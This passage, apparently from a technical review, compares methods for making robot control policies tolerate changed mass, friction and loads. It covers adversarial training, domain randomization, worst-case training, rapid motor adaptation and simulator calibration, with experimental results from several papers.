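The evidence for tolerance of changed mass is therefore experimental. Eysenbach and Levine compared SAC with two adversarial methods on tasks that change the robot's masses after training. SAC with a large α did at least as well as the adversarial methods, over five seeds. In another test, a search moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by up to 2 centimetres to make each policy fail. According to Eysenbach, the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded in 95% of trials, while the ordinary one almost never did. In a further test, the experimenters displaced an object midway through a task, and only the policy with the largest α could handle the larger displacements.

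Stanton and colleagues measured their gains over a SAC baseline with a fixed α of 0.2, which, given these results, may already provide some tolerance. An adversary might add more to an algorithm without an entropy bonus. But their experiment didn't vary α, and a larger value might have produced part of the same gain without an adversary. The effect of a fixed α also depends on the size of a robot's rewards. A bonus of 0.2 per unit of entropy matters less on a robot that earns 10 points per step than on the hopper, which earns fewer than 4.

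### Holding the adversary back

Recent methods try to stop the adversary from ruining the training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, do this by changing what it maximises. Their adversary pushes on a pendulum and seeks a high value of

total cost to the controller / total squared force

Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. The adversary therefore has less incentive to push as hard as it can. Lee and Lee call the method CoDRA.

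Their experiment also tests the 2017 hypothesis more directly than the benchmarks with an adapted RARL, because the adversaries in both CoDRA and RARL apply only forces in training, and the test then changes the masses. They trained each method with 20 seeds. They tested 15 combinations of pole and cart mass on a cart with a single pendulum. The table shows average costs, so lower is better.

| Training | Standard masses | Worst combination of masses |
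|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 39.23 |
| Adversary without restraint (RARL) | 0.59 | 21.85 |
| Restrained adversary (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 16.67 |

RARL did slightly worse than ordinary training in its worst combination, so training against adversarial forces gave no protection there. CoDRA did somewhat better, but its cost under standard masses was three times that of ordinary training. Training on random masses had the lowest worst-case cost, though it had the advantage of a training range that covered every mass in the test. The difference between its worst-case cost and CoDRA's is within the variation between seeds.

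On a double pendulum, which is much harder to balance, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses. It did badly in the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17 and the best method's was 1.65. Much of its advantage was already present with the standard masses. Ordinary training had about 30 times CoDRA's cost there, so it had hardly learned the task in the 100,000 steps allowed.

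The control with random pushes had an average cost of 1.28 across the nine combinations, compared with 0.89 for CoDRA, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. CoDRA was clearly better under moderate, constant sideways forces. Choosing pushes for the harm they do therefore improved resistance to pushes, but there is only weak evidence that it improved tolerance of changed mass. Stanton and colleagues found that adversarial training had an advantage over random noise on several robots, so the benefit may depend on the task and the kind of adversary.

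Other methods focus on the critic. In adversarial training, the adversary keeps changing, so the return the critic must estimate changes too. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each player several critics instead of the usual two, and use the critics' average estimate plus a bonus for their disagreement. The bonus encourages the robot to try actions whose value is uncertain, and it shrinks as training proceeds. They tested the policies without an adversary over a grid of physical constants such as mass and friction. On all four simulated tasks, UACER had a higher average return than SAC, RARL and three newer adversarial methods.

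A second method from the same group, RACER, discourages the adversary from attacking when the robot is already in a risky state, because a robot that is already falling has little to learn from another push. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, do this by reducing the adversary's reward in such states, for example when a walker's torso drops below 1.2 metres. RACER also penalises disagreement between its two critics.

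RACER had higher average scores than its rivals when mass, friction or joint damping changed, but the evidence that each of its parts helps is weak. On a walking task, the penalty on disagreement raised the average return across these changes from 214 to 264, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was almost 50 in both cases. A penalty ten times as strong lowered the return to 205. On the other three tasks, the gains were even smaller relative to the variation between seeds.

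Both methods build on an earlier adversarial algorithm called QARL. The tests that remove one component at a time leave the adversary in place, so they show which additions improve adversarial training. Measuring how much the adversary itself contributes would require training SAC with the same improved critics but without an adversary.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares random disturbances with ones chosen by an adversary, using simulated lunar landings. The team trained a controller first without disturbances, then with random ones, and finally against an adversary whose disturbances stayed within the same limits. The disturbances were an outside force, a misaligned thruster and a loss of engine efficiency, and the adversary could change each of them only gradually.

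They then tested each controller at increasing levels of disturbance, with 100 simulated landings per level and disturbance directions drawn at random. The adversarially trained controller was more robust than the randomly trained one at high levels but landed less precisely at some low ones. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues attribute this loss of precision to partial specialisation against the adversary, and recommend mixing adversarial, random and undisturbed episodes throughout training. If disturbances are usually mild, the adversarially trained controller could be less precise on most landings but still safer on the few with severe disturbances.

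## Randomising the physics in training, or sensing it in use

The most direct way to prepare a policy for a heavier body is to train it on heavier bodies. In domain randomization, the simulator draws new environment parameters z from a distribution w each time it resets, and usually holds them until the episode ends. The learning algorithm updates a single policy from all the episodes together, so the policy maximises

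J(π) = E over z drawn from w of [ R(π, p_z) ]

This is the mean return from the earlier list of scores, now used as a training objective. The distribution w supplies the weights, because bodies and floors drawn more often count for more.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the method to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint and the puck's mass and friction, and did little to calibrate the simulator. On the real arm, the best policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without it failed in all 10 of its trials.

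They then repeated the training, holding one group of parameters fixed each time. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed link masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Each version had only 12 to 27 trials, so the exact order is uncertain, but timing and sensor noise mattered at least as much as mass.

### How wide to draw

Peng and colleagues sampled link masses log-uniformly from a quarter to four times the standard value, so half of the samples were lighter than standard. Uniform sampling over the same range would have made only a fifth of them lighter.

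If the training range is too narrow, the policy may be used on bodies it was never trained on. *EPOpt* trained separate hopper policies at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9 kg, and each became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on. A policy trained on masses spread between 3 and 9 kg did well at every mass tested with almost no loss in performance, so evidently one way of hopping works for all these bodies.

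When no single behaviour works across the range of physics used in training, the policy has to compromise. A robot may walk slowly and carefully on every floor because some floors in training were icy. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Domain Randomization* that any fixed range may exclude the real robot or be so broad that the policy becomes overly conservative.

Difficult conditions can also hinder learning. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, some with noise added to the transition probabilities. In several noisy variants, agents trained without noise outscored agents trained in the same noisy game, so practising under the test conditions isn't always the best preparation for them. These were small grid games, and the noise could move pieces in ways the rules forbid, so the result is only weak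 evidence about heavier robots. As a precaution, developers of legged robots often start with narrow randomisation ranges and widen them as the policy improves.

### Training on the worst draws

A high mean can hide a few disasters, as it did for the randomised Ant policies described earlier. *EPOpt* replaces the mean over all draws with the mean over the worst fraction ε, which is the conditional value at risk used as a training objective. Each round of training has three steps:

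1. Draw 240 sets of parameters and run one episode with each.
2. Keep the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Update the policy from those episodes only.

Using only the chosen fraction of episodes from the start makes learning unstable, because the policy needs some good episodes to learn from. The first 100 rounds therefore use all the episodes, and the next 100 use the chosen fraction. The table shows hopper returns over a grid of torso masses, friction coefficients and joint properties.

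| Episodes used for updates | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of parameters | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
| All random draws | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 |
| Worst half | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 |
| Worst 10% | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 |
| Worst 5% | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on only the worst 10% of episodes then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing this to the worst 5% lowered the mean further and barely changed the 5th percentile, perhaps because each update then used only 12 episodes.

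The worst-fraction objective is also more sensitive to a badly chosen range. Suppose a tenth of the draws are bodies too heavy for any policy to move. These draws mostly waste simulation time under the mean objective, but under the worst-10% objective they can fill the whole batch, so the policy trains on almost nothing else. The achievability condition therefore matters when choosing training ranges as well as tests.

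*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) adds caution after training instead. The software plans a few steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics and shifts each predicted state, within a set radius, towards states of low value. This raised a hopper's return under changed torso mass and friction without retraining any network. Increasing the radius improved performance up to a point and then reduced it, so an engineer still has to choose how much caution to apply. The robot also has to plan at every step.

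### What recent motion reveals

How much a policy has to compromise depends on its inputs. Suppose a policy has to stop a cart on a frictionless track with pushes that last 0.1 seconds each. The cart weighs 1 kg or 2 kg, equally often. At 1 metre per second, a push of 10 N stops the light cart and 20 N stops the heavy one. A policy that receives only the current speed has to use the same force for both. If the penalty is the square of the remaining speed, the best single push is 12 N, which leaves the light cart rolling backwards at 0.2 metres per second and the heavy one forwards at 0.4.

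The first push also reveals the mass:

mass = force × duration / change in speed

The light cart's speed changed by 1.2 metres per second and the heavy cart's by 0.6, so the formula gives masses of 1 kg and 2 kg. A policy that receives the last push and the last two speeds can stop either cart exactly with its second push. Without that history, a policy cannot distinguish a heavy cart moving at 0.4 metres per second after one push from a light cart that started at that speed. A policy that repeats the 12 N rule leaves the heavy cart rolling at 0.16 metres per second after the second push.

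The push has to be strong enough to change the cart's speed by much more than the measurement error. If the measured change in speed may be off by 0.05 metres per second, the 12 N push gives the light cart's mass to within about 4%. A 1 N push changes the speed by only 0.1 metres per second, so the estimate could be anything from 0.67 to 2 kg.

Friction is harder to infer than mass, because a record of past steps doesn't reveal how much grip is left until a foot slips.

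Peng and colleagues tested whether memory helped on the puck task. Their best policy used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier states and actions from step to step. A randomised policy without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 real trials, and one that received the last eight states and actions succeeded in 70% of 20. The recurrent policy's 89% is higher, but with so few trials part of the difference could be luck.

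### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, brought this idea to a four-legged robot, the 12 kg Unitree A1. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, has two training phases, both in simulation, followed by deployment:

1. **Train the policy with privileged information.** A network called an encoder receives 17 numbers that describe the current conditions: the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local terrain height. It compresses them into a code of eight numbers. The walking policy receives this code along with the robot's state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together, so the code comes to contain whatever helps the policy choose its actions.
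2. **Train a second network to estimate the code.** A real robot can't read off the 17 numbers. An adaptation module therefore receives the last 50 states and actions, covering half a second, and learns to reproduce the encoder's code. During this phase the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are wrong at first, so the training data include stumbling as well as smooth walking.
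3. **Run both on the robot with frozen weights.** The module updates its estimate ten times a second. The policy chooses joint positions a hundred times a second, using the latest estimate.

The policy can change how it walks within a fraction of a second even though its weights stay fixed. In the terms used earlier, it is a frozen policy with memory.

In simulation, rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for ordinary domain randomization. A policy that received the true code instead of an estimate succeeded in 76.2%, so better estimates could have added less than three percentage points. The test redrew the physical constants about once a second on average, much more often than a load or floor usually changes.

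Kumar and colleagues also tried estimating the physical parameters instead of the code, and success fell to 56.5%. One reason they give is that different parameters can have the same effect on the motion. For example, a heavier body can have the same effect as weaker motors, and a policy that needs the same response to both doesn't need to distinguish them.

Using the method, the real A1 carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate over five trials per load. Training had included payloads of only up to 6 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, the robot rarely fell but stopped making progress above 8 kg.

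To test the robot on a slippery surface, the experimenters poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, the estimated code changed when the feet began to slip and stayed at its new values. The gait then returned roughly to its old rhythm, with higher knee torques. The robot therefore had to survive the first slip before it could adapt, as one would expect for friction.

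These hardware tests don't show how much memory adds to randomisation, because Kumar and colleagues left out the ordinary randomised policy to limit damage to the robot. They included that policy only in simulation. The policy with its module switched off is a poor substitute, because it had learned to rely on the code.

### Newer robots and heavier loads

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, return to estimating physical quantities, but only a few: the mass of the trunk and properties of the joints, such as their range of motion. They trained their module on 147 million simulated steps with 36 versions of a Unitree Go2. It settles on new values within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change. In simulation, a policy using these estimates clearly outperformed one that turns the history directly into actions. The real 15.7 kg robot kept walking with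 a 5 kg payload and with one leg locked, while policies without adaptation failed. An engineer can check an estimated mass against a set of scales, which isn't possible with an eight-number code.

The effect of a lopsided load depends on where the weight sits as well as its total mass. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) had a Go2 cross a 15 cm wide beam with weights on one side of its body. The heaviest load it carried across was 9 kg with the paper's method, LOAD, and 6 kg with a comparison method that handles the dynamics implicitly. When the weight was spread evenly, the robot carried 11 kg with LOAD, close to the manufacturer's limit of 10 to 12 kg. These maximum loads don't measure how often the robot succeeded.

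*LocoFormer* (2025) relies on a much longer memory. One policy controls various legged and wheeled robots and uses its record of earlier movements to adapt to each body.

Online estimation also works without a learned policy. *Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) describes a controller that plans with a simplified physical model and keeps correcting the model's mass. A robot using it carried an unknown 13.6 kg over flat ground at 0.5 metres per second and 11.3 kg over rough terrain. These loads are similar to the largest that the A1 carried with rapid motor adaptation, so the benefit may come more from estimating the load than from how the controller was built.

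### Beyond the trained range

Kumar and colleagues' robot carried twice its largest training payload, but the method doesn't guarantee that a policy will tolerate loads beyond those it trained on. *TACT-ful* (2026) compared two walking policies for a simulated humanoid, one of them trained to yield to outside forces. With 15 kg on the pelvis, the yielding policy succeeded in 50% of trials and the ordinary one in 38%. At 20 kg the rates were nearly equal, at 37% and 35%. The paper suggests that this load is near the edge of the training distribution. It may also be near the limit of what the robot's motors can handle, and telling the two explanations apart would require retraining a policy at 20 kg.

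Varying some physical parameters in training can make a policy tolerate changes in others. *EPOpt* trained a hopper policy with friction, damping and joint inertia varying but torso mass fixed at 6 kg. The policy still worked across a broad range of torso masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied too. Extra joint inertia makes the legs harder to accelerate, so training had already included an effect partly similar to that of extra mass.

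Engineers may not foresee a change. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, in *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), avoid having to list changes in advance by training a policy to do one task in several distinct ways, all nearly as good as the best. When conditions change, the agent tries each way for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. This method suits a robot that can safely fail a few times, but not one at the top of a staircase, where a failed attempt could cause a fall.

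Dai and colleagues retrain the policy for the new conditions. They argue that modules that infer conditions from history work poorly under severe disturbances. They first use simulation to train a policy and a neural network that predicts the robot's next state. They then record the real robot under its new load as it runs the finished policy, some earlier versions of it and some versions with added noise. They use this data to correct the prediction network, then train the policy further with PPO inside the corrected network, without more trials on the robot. They tested the method on a two-legged robot with a payload of up to 80% of its weight, and on an oiled surface. The robot has to stay controllable during recording, so the original policy already needs some tolerance of the new load.

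### Whether calibration can replace randomisation

If engineers could measure the robot well enough, they could train on the right constants and avoid the compromise. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) supports this view with a method that selects movements that are especially informative about inertia and motor properties, then adjusts the simulator until its motion matches the robot's recorded motion. On the Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1, the method gave significantly better tracking and task performance than domain randomization.

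The choice of movements matters because of the ambiguity that Kumar and colleagues noticed. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) designs movements that separate the effects of different parameters, so that an error in one estimate doesn't hide an error in another. In simulations of a Go2, a G1 and a small Crazyflie drone, these movements gave more accurate estimates and policies that transferred better. On a real Booster K1 humanoid, the fitted simulator matched the robot's motion more closely.

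Dai and colleagues object that a rigid-body simulator can't represent every real effect, and that more data doesn't help when no setting of the simulator matches reality. Calibration also describes only the conditions at the time of measurement, so it can replace randomisation for constants, such as the mass of a thigh, but not for things that change during use, such as loads and floors.

The two methods also combine well. *EPOpt* describes a procedure that starts with a broad distribution over torso mass and friction, runs the policy in the target environment, and gives more weight to the parameter values that best explain the resulting motion. In this test, the target was another simulated hopper with parameters far from the initial distribution. After five episodes there, the policy hopped without falling, and after eleven it performed well. Ordinary training from scratch would have needed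 more than 20,000 episodes. An engineer could use the same procedure to narrow the ranges for a robot's fixed constants while keeping wide ranges for the loads it carries.

### The methods side by side

Chen and colleagues provide the broadest current comparison. Their main experiment covers 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones on locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle-control tasks. It uses 220 altered conditions, half for algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator and half for algorithms that learn from logged data. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran each resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition with its weights frozen.

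The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones on the rescaled returns described earlier, by 10.3 points under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 under the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. A few of the conditions are attacks, such as a disturbance that always opposes the chosen action, so these averages don't describe benign shifts alone.

Part of the lead reflects differences in the underlying algorithms. The methods that alter the training environment, including domain randomization and RARL, gained 6.6 points over the standard algorithms they build on (95% interval 3.8 to 9.6). The other online robust methods gained 5.5 points over theirs (2.8 to 8.3). The intervals overlap too much to rank the two groups.

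The training ranges probably explain some of the decline as well. On the hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the randomised version of SAC trained with gravity, body and motor gearing within 10% of standard. That range matches the mildest test level, and the other three levels lie outside it. The experiment therefore shows how well narrow randomisation extrapolates, and a policy trained on wider ranges might have kept more of its lead.

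Chen and colleagues also tested one source of change at a time on the hopper. Randomised SAC performed best when the dynamics shifted or actions were delayed, although it had not been trained with delays. A method that trains against altered observations performed best when the observations or actions were disturbed. SAC does better than PPO on this benchmark's locomotion tasks, so the base algorithm may account for part of the randomised policy's lead.

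Shifts in the dynamics did more damage than any other single source in the two tests that combine several changes, one on a hopper and one on an arm that pushes an object. But on the hopper, "dynamics" includes friction, link masses, motor gearing and pushes, whereas a delay of only 8 or 16 milliseconds reduced the score by about two thirds on its own. The arm's ranges come from Peng and colleagues but are 2.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, so its losses are little evidence of what ordinary loads would do. Neither of the two algorithms tested had trained on random physics, so the results don't show how much of the harm randomisation would have prevented.

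In the drawer task mentioned earlier, the policy that opened the drawer reliably but never stayed within the safety budget was trained using PPO with domain randomisation. It succeeded even though all the test conditions lay outside the training ranges. But its objective did not limit the strain on the joints, and training on more masses and frictions would not have added such a limit. SPiDR, which matched its success and usually stayed within the budget, trains under a cost limit and adds a penalty wherever the predicted next state varies strongly with the randomly drawn physics.

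In their last test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, the pretrained model that failed to lift the heavier box in Lee and colleagues' experiment, to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest gravity change tested, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered 13% of the image, while brightening altered about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

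Performance here means how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the robot inserted the battery. Motors that hold commanded positions can follow a recording well even when gravity changes, so the 0.95 is weak evidence that the model would still work when the robot holds a heavier object.
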